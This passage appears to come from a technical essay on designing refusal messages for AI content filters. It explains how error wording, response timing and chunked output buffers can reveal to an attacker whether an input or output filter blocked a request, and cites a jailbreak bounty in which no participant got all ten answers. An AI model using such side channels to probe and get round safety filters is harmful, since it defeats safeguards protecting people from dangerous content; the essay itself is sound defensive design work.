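Some error messages reveal which stage blocked a request. Qwen's errors named the stage, and Anthropic's developer interface distinguishes a rejected question from an answer stopped partway. If the question passed but the answer was blocked, an attacker knows that the model did not refuse and can concentrate on the output filter. Debenedetti and colleagues compare side channels of this kind to encryption systems that were secure until attackers could exploit their error reports.

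The obvious response, showing everyone the same message whatever the cause, mostly hurts people who have done nothing wrong. A nurse who gets "Something went wrong" can't tell whether to rephrase a question about overdoses, try again later or complain. Developers can't repair a fault if it looks the same as a block, and false positives go unreported because nobody recognizes them.

Even if all refusal messages have the same wording, their timing can reveal which filter sent them. A message that arrives after half a second probably came from the input filter, and one that arrives after four seconds probably came from the output filter. To hide the difference, the operator would have to delay the early messages, making people whose questions were rejected wait unnecessarily. A hold-back buffer that releases text in chunks also reveals where the blocked text was. If the answer stops after two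 chunks, the user knows that something in the third triggered the filter. Checking the whole answer before releasing any of it avoids this second leak.

For dangerous general knowledge, a fairly informative message seems worth the risk. A message such as "This answer was blocked by our rules on biological weapons" reveals little to an attacker that wasn't already obvious from the question, and it gives an honest student something to appeal against. The first Anthropic bounty offers some support for this. Sharma and colleagues described the system's design to the participants and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had met the standard before letting them try once more. Nobody got all ten answers, although a real attacker could try again far more often.

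For confidential data, the message should always be the same, because the existence of a match may itself be secret. The application can still give the user a reference number to quote to the help desk, where someone authorized to see the operator's records can look up which filter acted and why. The application should give the same reply whether the document doesn't exist or the user isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise the temporary worker could learn that a redundancy plan exists by asking for one.
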